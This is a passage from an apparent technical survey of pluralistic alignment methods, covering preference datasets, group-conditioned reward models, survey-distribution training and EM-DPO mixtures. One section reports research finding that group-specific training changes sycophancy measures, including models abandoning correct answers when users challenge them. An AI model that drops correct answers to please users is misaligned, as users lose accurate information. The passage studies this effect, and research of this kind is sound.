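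In a small simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues created three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and collected one judgement from each simulated person. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite types from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, but lowered it for the remaining type from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true types reached 71% to 77%, so the extra option closed only part of the gap.

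Full rankings are even more informative. According to results collected by Fang and colleagues, full rankings of six responses can generically identify two hidden groups, and full rankings of ten can identify 24. But ranking ten long responses is a lot of work for an annotator.

Papers use "ternary" in two senses. Chidambaram and colleagues use it for a choice among three responses, where the third response helps reveal what people want. Saravanan and colleagues use it for a comparison of two responses that allows a third answer, such as a tie or an abstention. The option to abstain shows how many people have no preference between the two responses.

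### Linking each person's judgements

A simpler remedy is to give each annotator an anonymous identifier and collect several judgements from each. In the blunt-and-gentle population, a person whose scores for two responses differ by 2 picks their preferred style 88% of the time. If everyone judges two such pairs, someone who picks the blunt response in one will probably pick it in the other. The two choices agree in style 79% of the time, compared with 50% if people choose at random. Pooled win rates hide this pattern, but a developer can see it by using the identifiers to link each person's choices.

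How many judgements each person must give depends on what the developer wants to learn. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, to determine one person's reward from that person's comparisons alone, the number of varied comparisons must grow with the number of parameters in the reward model, which is unrealistic for a large network. Methods that assume a few shared types can pool evidence across people, so they need fewer comparisons from each person, but there is still a minimum. In the simulations in *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), modelling diverse preferences could reduce accuracy when each person had supplied too few comparisons.

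### Responses that people can disagree about

Even perfect records can't reveal different groups if the responses being compared are all alike. For example, when a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, comparing them won't reveal this difference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how common this is. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses selected to differ on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also collected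 answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their answers matched only 41% of human preferences.

Developers usually generate candidates by sampling independently from one or more models. On average, 15% of sets of four responses sampled this way contained at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that emphasised security. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help. Asking one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

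Models trained to favour a particular value hardly beat the original model when the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 models. With the more varied candidates, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so this is evidence about what models can learn from training, not about how satisfied people would be.

If a developer also trains a single pooled reward, adding candidate responses that express less common values can change which response wins, because the Borda count depends on which alternatives are included.

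### Instructions that remove disagreement

Annotators often work from a rubric that tells them what to look for. Chen and colleagues examined Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of human preferences between AI-generated images. In the training data, more than one user had labelled 12,487 pairs, and users disagreed on only 701 of them (94.38% agreement). They agreed on all 2,714 such pairs in the validation and test data.

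Chen and colleagues blame strict rubrics, which in this case told people to consider how attractive an image was and how well it fitted the prompt. Annotators then apply the developer's criteria instead of their own. Recruitment can have the same effect. Researchers building a well-known dataset of Reddit summaries kept only annotators who agreed with them sufficiently, and agreement with researchers was a hiring criterion for the image dataset ImageReward.

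This is plausible, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare the same task with and without a rubric. The rubric is also unlikely to explain the validation and test data, which would contain about 150 disagreements if annotators had disagreed as often as in the training set. Some kind of filtering seems more likely.

Rubrics are useful when the developer wants a consistent answer to a definite question, such as whether a summary contains a factual error. But if the aim is to find out what different people like, high agreement may only show that the annotators followed the rubric.

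### What four datasets can support

Researchers in this field often use one of four public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains people's conversations with language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment, which uses their sampling method. OpinionQA, from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), consists of opinion polls. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated people as well as simulated responses.

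| Dataset | People | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 participants from 75 countries | 68,371 responses, each with a score from 1 to 100 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | 233,319 choices of the best of four responses |
| OpinionQA | Thousands of US respondents per poll | Answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions |
| PERSONA | 1,586 simulated US residents | 317,200 pairs of responses |

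**PRISM** has the broadest geographic coverage of the four. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. Each participant filled in a detailed profile, and an anonymous identifier links it to their ratings. In the first turn of a conversation, people rated up to four responses from different models on a slider, which gives a ranking and some idea of how strongly they felt. However, scores are hard to compare between people because one person's 70 may be another's 50.

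The main limitation is that participants wrote their own prompts. Only one person judged each set of responses, so the data don't show two people disagreeing about the same responses. Differences between groups may also reflect the topics they chose. The sample includes census-matched groups from the US and the UK, but it contains only English speakers and leans towards white, Western and educated people.

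**Community Alignment** fills some of these gaps. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. About two thirds of the choices are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of them in writing. This makes it the most suitable of the four for finding hidden groups among real people. Ten people are still too few to estimate shares for a single prompt, since an even split among ten has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. The annotators came from a commercial labelling platform, although a subset of 2,215 of them is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

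**OpinionQA** takes its questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center and gives the distribution of answers for 60 US demographic groups. It is a good reference for distributional pluralism because Pew samples carefully and supplies weights to correct for sampling bias. But respondents answered survey questions and did not judge chatbot replies. Someone's opinion on gun control doesn't show whether they want a long answer about it or one that agrees with them. Santurkar and colleagues recommend using the data to examine models and warn against indiscriminately optimising models to match it.

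Group labels in any of these datasets also become less useful as the groups get smaller. If a sample of 400 people from one country is split by gender and three age bands, the six groups average about 67 people each, and a 50–50 split in one group's answers has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani add that a demographic label defines whose answers to count, but doesn't show that those people share a viewpoint.

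With **PERSONA**, a developer can generate as many judgements as they want at low cost. Castricato and colleagues drew demographic profiles from US census records and had GPT-4 add personal details. GPT-4 then answered prompts from PRISM without seeing a profile, and rewrote each answer to suit one persona. The dataset labels the rewritten version as preferred. When GPT-4 played the persona and judged the two versions, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

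The researchers also asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, and GPT-4 agreed with them substantially. But these people were guessing what someone else would like, so the test shows only that people and GPT-4 interpret a profile in similar ways. It doesn't show whether real people who fit the profile would make the same choices. PERSONA is therefore useful for checking whether an algorithm can recover differences that the developer has put into the data, but it can't show how common those differences are in a population.

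### Dividing a labelling budget

A developer can also combine simulated and human judgements by having a language model predict what each person would choose and paying for human answers to only some of the questions. The predictions will be less accurate for some people than for others, so the developer has to decide whose answers to buy.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose buying one answer at a time, always choosing the one with the largest estimated benefit. For person $i$ and question $j$, the benefit is approximately

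$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\; (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho-1}, \qquad s_{ij} = q\,(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the first response, and $q$ is the average prediction of three other models. The score $s_{ij}$ estimates the squared error that a human answer would remove. If the model predicts 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the score is 0.57. If the model predicts 0.5, the score is 0.25 whatever the others predict. The method therefore favours confident predictions that are far from the other models' average over uncertain predictions.

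The other terms determine who gets priority. $M$ is the number of questions per person, and $w_i$ is a weight the developer chooses. $U_i$ measures how accurate the person's labels are so far, where 1 is perfect, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, 0.5 in the experiments. If $\rho$ is 1, current accuracy does not affect priority. If $\rho$ is −5, someone with an accuracy of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with 0.87.

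Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people, using labels already in the data as the human answers. They collected answers to 20% of the questions and trained policies with DPO. Replacing all the AI labels with true ones made the policies better at predicting preferences. With 20% of the answers, their method achieved 75% to 86% of that improvement on average, while the strongest competing method achieved 50% to 59%.

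With $\rho$ at 1, doubling the weight of a chosen 10% of people gave them more than a third of the budget. Their label accuracy rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served 10% fell. Setting $\rho$ to −5 reduced these losses but also reduced the chosen group's gain. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the average can leave one group with very inaccurate labels even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's minimum requirement.

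These differences had mostly disappeared after training. In the two datasets where the researchers varied the priorities, doing so changed each measure of how well the policy predicted the preferences of people in the training data by at most 0.13 percentage points. Using their method instead of collecting answers at random improved the same measures by at least 0.37 points. In these experiments, choosing informative questions affected the trained model more than choosing whom to favour.

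## Training on known group labels

If every comparison carries a group label, a developer can train on the label as well as the text. The reward $r_g$ then depends on the group $g$, and the usual reward-model loss becomes a weighted sum over groups:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_g \alpha_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r_g(x,y_w)-r_g(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the group's set of comparisons and $\alpha_g$ is its weight. If the developer averages over all comparisons, $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the data, and large groups dominate any part of the model that the groups share. Equal weights prevent this but magnify the effect of chance errors in a small group's data. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds a requirement that the reward model rank pairs correctly about equally often for every group. The same conditioning works for DPO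 if the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ becomes $\pi(y\mid x,g)$.

### Four ways to condition on a group

All four designs below can use this loss. They differ in how they build $r_g$, and therefore in what the groups share.

| Design | Reward for group $g$ | What groups share | Cost of adding a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the prompt | $r_\theta(g,x,y)$ | All weights | A few words |
| Learned group vector | $r_\theta(x,y,v_g)$ | All weights except the vector | Up to a few thousand numbers |
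| One output head per group | $w_g^\top h_\theta(x,y)$ | Everything below the last layer | A few thousand numbers |
| One adapter per group | $r_{\theta+\Delta_g}(x,y)$ | Only the frozen original weights | Millions of numbers and a training run |

When the prompt includes a group label, the model can use what it learned about that label from ordinary text. This helps a group with few comparisons if the associations are accurate, but makes the model stereotype the group if they aren't.

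A learned vector $v_g$ has no meaning before training, so it adds no prior knowledge or prejudice about the group. The developer can add a group later by freezing the network and fitting only the new vector, but a group with no comparisons has no usable vector.

With separate heads, the shared network turns each prompt and response into a list of features $h_\theta$, and each head $w_g$ weights those features differently. With 4,096 features, each head has 4,096 weights, too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen comparisons. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, built a related model of how people rate toxic comments, with one layer per group and one head per annotator. Its score for 2,116 men varied by about 0.5 points between runs. For 23 non-binary annotators it varied by about 7 points, partly because the test data for them were also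 scarce.

Adapters usually use low-rank adaptation, which keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072. Each group's adapter trains only on that group's comparisons, so a small group gains nothing from the other groups' data.

There are two common remedies for small groups. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on the pooled comparisons first, then continues training it on the minority group's comparisons alone. The other remedy is partial pooling, which Wu and Bodhwani recommend for sparse groups as long as the developer states the assumptions behind it. For output heads, it could take this form:

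$$\sum_g n_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(w_g) \;+\; \lambda\sum_g \lVert w_g-\bar{w}\rVert^2$$

where $n_g$ is the number of comparisons from group $g$, $\mathcal{L}_g$ is its average loss, $\bar w$ is the average head and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards it. If $n_g$ is small, the second term keeps the group's head close to the average. As $n_g$ grows, the group's own choices take over. A small group with unusual preferences will therefore look more ordinary than it is.

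### Predicting a group's preferences from a few answers

A developer may have plenty of data on some groups and only a handful of answers from the one that matters. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a small separate network to infer a group's preferences from a few examples. It works as follows:

1. A frozen language model converts each survey question, together with one of its possible answers, into a vector $x_i$.
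2. The target $y_i^g$ is the share of group $g$ that chose the answer.
3. Each training step draws a group at random and splits its data into $m$ context examples, with their shares visible, and target examples, with their shares hidden.
4. The small network predicts the hidden shares from the visible ones, and a final step makes the shares for each question add up to one.
5. For a new group, the developer supplies a few of its answers as context. No weights change.

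With $n$ examples from the group, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^g \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}^g\big)\Big]$$

The network's prediction does not depend on the order of the context examples, since the order in which a group answered should not matter. Its output can serve as a reward for training a policy or as a score for choosing the best of several responses.

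Zhao, Dang and Grover tested the network on 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, always on groups left out of its training. With 15 or 20 context examples, its predictions scored 7.1% higher than the strongest alternative for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries. A close competitor, which fine-tuned the whole language model to use such examples, took about 4.7 times as long to train. Training a separate reward model for each group worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning for each group, perhaps because the reward models overfitted so few examples. That comparison doesn't show how separate models would do with thousands of examples per group.

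In 2023, putting a group's answers into the prompt of base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters made their predictions worse than giving them no group information. This is no longer true of more capable models, at least for predicting a group's most common answer. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a description of a group and example questions with the group's most common answers. The model then predicted the most common answer to new questions 71.2% of the time for countries and 81.0% for US political groups, well above its accuracy with the description alone.

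They also replaced the human answers in the examples with answers inferred by a language model. A search procedure starts from random answers and looks for a set in which each answer is easy to predict from the others. These examples worked as well as the human ones, reaching 71.7% and 81.9% accuracy. Example answers that were equally accurate but less consistent with one another did about 8 percentage points worse.

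This method changes no weights and needs no answers from the group, but it can only draw on what the model has already learned about the group. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or US independents, and got worse for Brazil. A developer who has no answers from a group can't tell which of these outcomes applies to it.

### Training on survey distributions

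Predicting a group's most common answer discards everyone who disagrees with it. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to predict the whole distribution of answers. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew polls, each with the answers of 22 US groups. The prompt contains a question and a group description, such as living in the South. For each pairing of question and group, the loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the human answers and the model's:

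$$\sum_a p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

Here $p_H(a)$ is the share of the group that chose answer $a$, and $p_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is large when the model almost rules out an answer that many people give. If 30% of a group choose an answer, that answer adds about 1.02 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 1%, but only about 0.05 when the model gives it 25%. All the groups share a single adapter, so adding a group requires only a description of it.

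The researchers measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must move along the answer scale, and how far, to match the real answers. For Llama 2 7B on OpinionQA, training reduced the distance from 0.173 to 0.106. Giving every answer equal probability gives a distance of 0.178, so the untrained model hardly used the group description. A fresh sample of the real respondents gives 0.031. The paper reports reductions of 32% to 46% against the best alternatives, but the average distances it lists for its four models give reductions of 32% to 40%.

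Training also made the model's output depend on what the group labels mean. When Suh and colleagues deliberately named the wrong education group, the trained model's error grew with the difference in education between the named group and the real one. The untrained model showed no such pattern. Training had covered only two of the six education groups in this test. For age groups missing from the training data, the method closed 44.7% of the gap between prompting and a fresh human sample, compared with 46.7% for groups in the training data.

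The gains were similar across those 22 groups, ranging from 38% to 54% of the gap. The researchers suspect this is because each group had the same number of training examples. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement.

For a new group with no answers, training on known group labels has replaced Group Preference Optimization, which needs some answers from the group. If a few answers are available, it's less clear which method is better, because Suh and colleagues didn't compare the two. When they gave Llama 3 70B five example distributions in the prompt, its error was higher than with the group description alone (0.166 against 0.138). So training is still better for predicting the full spread of answers, although examples now work well for predicting the most common one.

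### Matching a group's spread of views in written replies

A survey model outputs probabilities for fixed options, whereas a chatbot has to write a reply. Standard DPO makes the majority's reply dominate even within a single group. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, introduced Group Distributional Preference Optimization to avoid this. The model first produces a short marker for a belief $b$, such as "very bad job", and then a reply that expresses it:

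$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(b\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,b)$$

The loss treats the two steps separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(b\mid x),\,p^*(b\mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(b\mid x)}_{\text{match the shares of each belief}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l\mid x,b)}_{\text{write a reply that fits the belief}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the distribution of beliefs in the group. Suppose one person thinks the European Union has handled climate change badly and prefers a critical reply, while another prefers a favourable one. In ordinary DPO, their comparisons push the same probabilities in opposite directions. With belief markers, each comparison applies only after its own marker, so the two no longer conflict.

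Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn international survey questions into conversations, and trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They compared each model's distribution of beliefs with the survey's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. For the US version of Pythia-2.8B, the distance was 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after the new method. Training on the DPO term alone did not make the model's distribution match the survey's. The new method also came closest to the target distribution on a dataset of real Amazon film reviews, where star ratings served as the beliefs.

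However, these distances cover only the belief markers, not the replies that users read. GPT-4o judged that only 58% of the US model's replies expressed the belief the model had just stated, though this was better than the 47% for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The views in the replies could therefore be much further than 0.068 from the survey.

The method needs data in which each comparison comes with a stated belief, and Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each group. A developer could use the same loss to train one model for all three countries by adding a country label to the prompt, but they left this to future work. Their models, with 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters, are very small by current standards. Later researchers have adapted their way of turning survey questions into conversations, including for the largest comparison of group-specific training described here.

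### One adapter per group: 156 conditioned models

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) conditioned four models on 13 US groups in three ways, giving 156 models. The base models were Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each group was defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. The simplest method put a one-line persona in the prompt. The other two trained one adapter per group, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO.

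The researchers rewrote OpinionQA questions as chat messages and generated replies arguing for each answer. In each training comparison, the winning reply argued for the group's most common answer and the losing reply for a different one. They left out questions where all the compared groups had the same most common answer. Groups within a category, such as the three income groups, had the same questions and the same number of training comparisons.

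They then tested models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. The table shows how often a model favoured a group's most common answer when conditioned on that group and when conditioned on another group in the same category.

| Method | Conditioned on that group | Conditioned on another group |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
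| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The persona prompt had almost no effect. Supervised fine-tuning raised both figures, so part of its gain came from favouring generally popular answers. DPO raised only the first figure, which suggests it taught the models something specific to each group. Even so, the DPO models missed the group's most common answer on about six in ten of these questions.

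DPO improved the match for every group but also widened the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups in all five categories. The increase was statistically clear for political leaning, gender and marital status, but not for education or income. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, roughly doubling the gap. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them.

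Equal amounts of data therefore don't produce equal results. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues don't treat the differences as proof of unfairness, since some groups' answers may be further from the base model's or less consistent with one another. They trained each adapter only once, so repeated runs could give somewhat different gaps, though the political and gender patterns held in all four base models.

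### Side effects on sycophancy

A model that learns to give the answers a group likes might also learn to put pleasing its users ahead of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested for this with prompts that contained no clues about the user's group. Some were Reddit posts from people who asked whether they had behaved badly, and whom the forum had judged to have done so. Others were factual questions, either with a mistaken hint from the user or with the follow-up "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

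Of the seven measures, three shifted by an amount that depended on the group:

- how warmly the model affirmed the person who wrote the post
- how much accuracy it lost when the user challenged its answer
- how often it abandoned a correct answer after a challenge

Under DPO, training on Republican answers made all four base models less affirming, while training on Democratic answers made three of the four more affirming. Training on Democratic answers also made all four abandon fewer correct answers when challenged, but training on Republican answers made them no more resistant to challenges. Affirmation also rose with the education level of the group that gave the answers.

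The Democratic versions affirmed people more but accepted their account of the conflict less, so these changes are not a general increase in sycophancy. Averaging the seven measures would hide such shifts. In 9 of the 52 DPO models, the average barely changed although at least one measure moved by more than a standard deviation.

More affirmation may reflect the views a model was trained on rather than sycophancy. For example, training on one group's views about family obligations may change how a model judges a family quarrel. The factual tests are easier to interpret because they have correct answers.

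Supervised fine-tuning made all 52 of its models blunter, by more than one point on a five-point scale, while models trained with DPO stayed close to the base models' style. DPO also produced the larger gain in opinion match in 83% of the paired comparisons, so on this evidence it's the better choice for group adapters.

### Group feedback compared with other design choices

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used people's ratings of chatbot responses, rather than the survey answers that the 156 models learned from. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, rated responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers trained seven models with DPO on different versions of these ratings. In one experiment, they compared DPO with Group Relative Policy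 Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose "groups" are sets of responses to one prompt, not groups of people. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Design choice | Comparison | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Women or men | 0.035 | – |
| Whose ratings | Liberals or conservatives | – | 0.049 |
| Whose ratings | White or Black participants | – | 0.046 |
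| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 | – |
| Handling disagreement | All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 | – |
| Optimiser | DPO or Group Relative Policy Optimization | 0.139 | 0.055 |

In each row, training on the first option led to lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness. For toxicity, the choice between women's and men's ratings made less difference than any technical choice, and the choice of optimiser made about four times as much difference. For emotional awareness, the group effects were almost as large as the optimiser's.

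Majority voting also shrinks the training set, from about three ratings per response to one. But averaging the ratings shrinks it just as much, and models trained on averages reduced toxicity nearly as much as those trained on all the ratings (0.229 against 0.242). This suggests that majority voting does harm mainly by erasing minority ratings. Training only on unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but participants disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so very little data remained.

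The study shows what changes a model's behaviour, but not whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings. A model can have low toxicity without serving a group well. The study also shows that a developer comparing groups has to hold the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement and the optimiser constant, because otherwise a difference between two models may have little to do with whose feedback they received.

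### How much a label predicts

Critics of group labels argue that they hide variation within groups and encourage stereotypes. This variation can be large. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group agree with a statement. Knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of the best guess of their answer from 50% to 60%, and group membership accounts for only 4% of the variance in answers. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would contradict 40% of that group's members.

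Real ratings show similar limits. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Women agreed with one another no more than men did.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much group labels help to predict individuals' ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. Some versions received each annotator's age, gender, race and education, and others received a unique identifier for each annotator. For annotators who appeared in the training data, the demographic details improved predictions slightly, and the identifier improved them much more. Adding the demographic details to the identifier made little difference.

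The demographic details were almost useless for new annotators. Most of the earlier improvement had come from people with a unique combination of attributes, so the model had been using the details to recognise individuals. A developer who tests a group-conditioned model on the same people it was trained on will therefore overestimate how much the labels contribute.

The 2023 model with one layer per group gave a similar result. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues shuffled 5,002 annotators into random groups of the same sizes and found no significant loss of accuracy. But each annotator also had a separate head, so this shows only that group labels add little once a model has a person's own ratings. The labels may still help when those ratings are missing.

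These results are compatible with the success of SubPOP. Suh and colleagues predicted how opinions divide within a whole group, and a label can help with that even if it gives little information about any one member. A label's usefulness also depends on the subject. Political leaning is closely tied to opinions on public policy, and Zhao, Xiao and colleagues found the largest gains in that category. There's less reason to expect age or education to determine whether someone finds an email polite.

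The risk of stereotyping is greatest when a developer relies on the label alone. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open models to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. They compared the models' ratings with those from members of each group. Without a profile, the chat models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved the ratings slightly closer to those of men and White annotators, but further from those of women and of Black and Asian annotators. In models without chat training, adding a profile moved the ratings closer to those of every group, so the researchers suspect chat training is a cause.

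The largest errors were in offensiveness ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but naming them in the prompt raised the chat models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet naming women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Each text had only about six ratings, so the distribution for any one group and text is rough, but the averages draw on more than 12,000 offensiveness ratings.

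A developer can reduce this risk by training on judgements from the group itself and testing on members whose judgements were not in the training data. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing questions on which groups hardly differ. If naming a group changes the model's answers to those questions, as naming women did for judgements of offensiveness, the model is introducing a false difference.

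## Discovering hidden groups with a mixture of reward models

When group labels are missing or predict little about preferences, a developer can look for hidden groups in people's choices, provided the data show which comparisons came from the same person. The usual tool is a mixture of reward models, in which each model, called a component, represents one pattern of preferences.

Training a mixture involves a circular problem. A developer who knew the groups could train a reward model for each, and a developer who had the reward models could work out who belongs to which group. Expectation-maximization, a statistical method from 1977, starts with a guess and improves it:

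1. Start several reward models that differ from one another.
2. Assign each annotator to the model that best explains their choices.
3. Retrain each model on the annotators assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

### Hard and soft assignment

Let $P_k(c_{ij})$ be the probability that reward model $k$ gives to annotator $i$'s $j$th choice under the Bradley-Terry model. The product over all of a person's choices measures how well the model explains them. Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment, which puts each annotator entirely in the group with the highest product:

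$$k_i = \arg\max_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij}), \qquad r_k \leftarrow \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\;\sum_j -\log P_r(c_{ij})$$

The second formula retrains each model on its own group with the usual reward-model loss. Chidambaram and colleagues use soft assignment, which gives each annotator a probability $\gamma_{ik}$ of belonging to each group:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}, \qquad \eta_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}, \qquad r_k \leftarrow \arg\min_{r} \sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j -\log P_r(c_{ij})$$

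Here $\eta_k$ is group $k$'s estimated share of the $n$ annotators.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. Model 1 gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, whose product is 0.336. Model 2 gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, whose product is 0.06. If the groups are equally large, the annotator belongs to group 1 with probability 0.336/(0.336 + 0.06), or about 0.85. If group 1 contains only 20% of annotators, the probability falls to 0.0672/(0.0672 + 0.048), or about 0.58.

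Hard assignment puts this person in group 1 in both cases, because it ignores group sizes. With equal groups, soft assignment gives their comparisons 85% weight when it retrains model 1 and 15% when it retrains model 2. The choice between hard and soft assignment matters less as each person supplies more data. After twelve comparisons like these, the probability of group 1 is above 99% even if only 20% of people belong to it.

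With very little data per person, hard assignment can produce groups that don't exist. Suppose everyone prefers the same one of two responses but picks it only 70% of the time, and each person compares the two once. Hard assignment can put everyone who picked that response in one group and everyone else in the other, then train two models that predict these choices with near certainty, even though the differences are random error. Soft assignment doesn't force this split, because any two models whose weighted average prediction is 70% fit the data equally well. But it can't determine which two models are correct, because one comparison per person isn't enough to identify the groups.

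Each full round of soft assignment and retraining fits the data at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is far from the best. The models have to start out different, because identical models fit any given annotator equally well and never separate.

### A test with 60 simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues tested hard assignment on the pairs of opposed groups they had simulated with GPT-4. In one pair, one group wanted elementary-level answers and the other wanted PhD-level answers. The researchers mixed data from 30 annotators in each group and trained two reward models based on Tulu2-7B. After the fourth round, the procedure had placed all 60 annotators in the correct group. It did similarly well on the other two pairs.

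This was an easy case because the researchers set the number of groups correctly, the groups were the same size, and everyone in a group followed the same instruction. The groups also wanted opposite things, so each choice was strong evidence of which group an annotator belonged to. If one group's model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 80% and the other's gives each 20%, five choices favour the first group by 1,024 to 1.

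Real groups overlap more than those in the test, and members of the same group still differ in other ways. The test also left out the unequal group sizes that had caused problems for a single reward model.

### Training a policy for each hidden group

Chidambaram and colleagues adapted expectation-maximization to train policies directly. In their method, EM-DPO, each hidden group has its own policy $\pi_k$, and the policy supplies the probability of a choice:

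$$P_k(y_w \text{ chosen from } Y \mid x) = \frac{\rho_k(y_w)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y\in Y}\rho_k(y)^{\beta}}, \qquad \rho_k(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$Y$ is the set of responses that the annotator chose from. With two responses, this is the probability in the ordinary DPO loss, and with three, it is the probability of choosing a given response as the best. Each round computes $\gamma_{ik}$ from these probabilities, then trains every policy with DPO, weighting annotator $i$'s comparisons by $\gamma_{ik}$. All the policies start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, so the researchers first cluster the annotators by the text of the responses they preferred. A developer can offer the resulting policies separately or combine them into one compromise policy.

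The larger of their two experiments used international opinion surveys. The researchers simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each annotator answered 32 questions, with answers drawn at random from the real distribution of survey answers in their country. The base model was Mistral 7B, and EM-DPO ran for five rounds without using the country labels. The results in the table are averages over the four countries. The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses.

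| Method | Policies | Accuracy | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 73.0% | 1.03 |
| Clustering by response text, then DPO | 2 | 73.3% | 1.11 |
| EM-DPO | 4 | 73.5% | 1.38 |
| DPO with true country labels | 4 | 74.0% | 1.11 |

Even the true labels improved accuracy by only one percentage point, so there was little room for any clustering method to improve it. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO has larger margins than the labelled models because it found structure within countries. But margins can also grow when a policy becomes more confident without being right more often, and accuracy barely changed.

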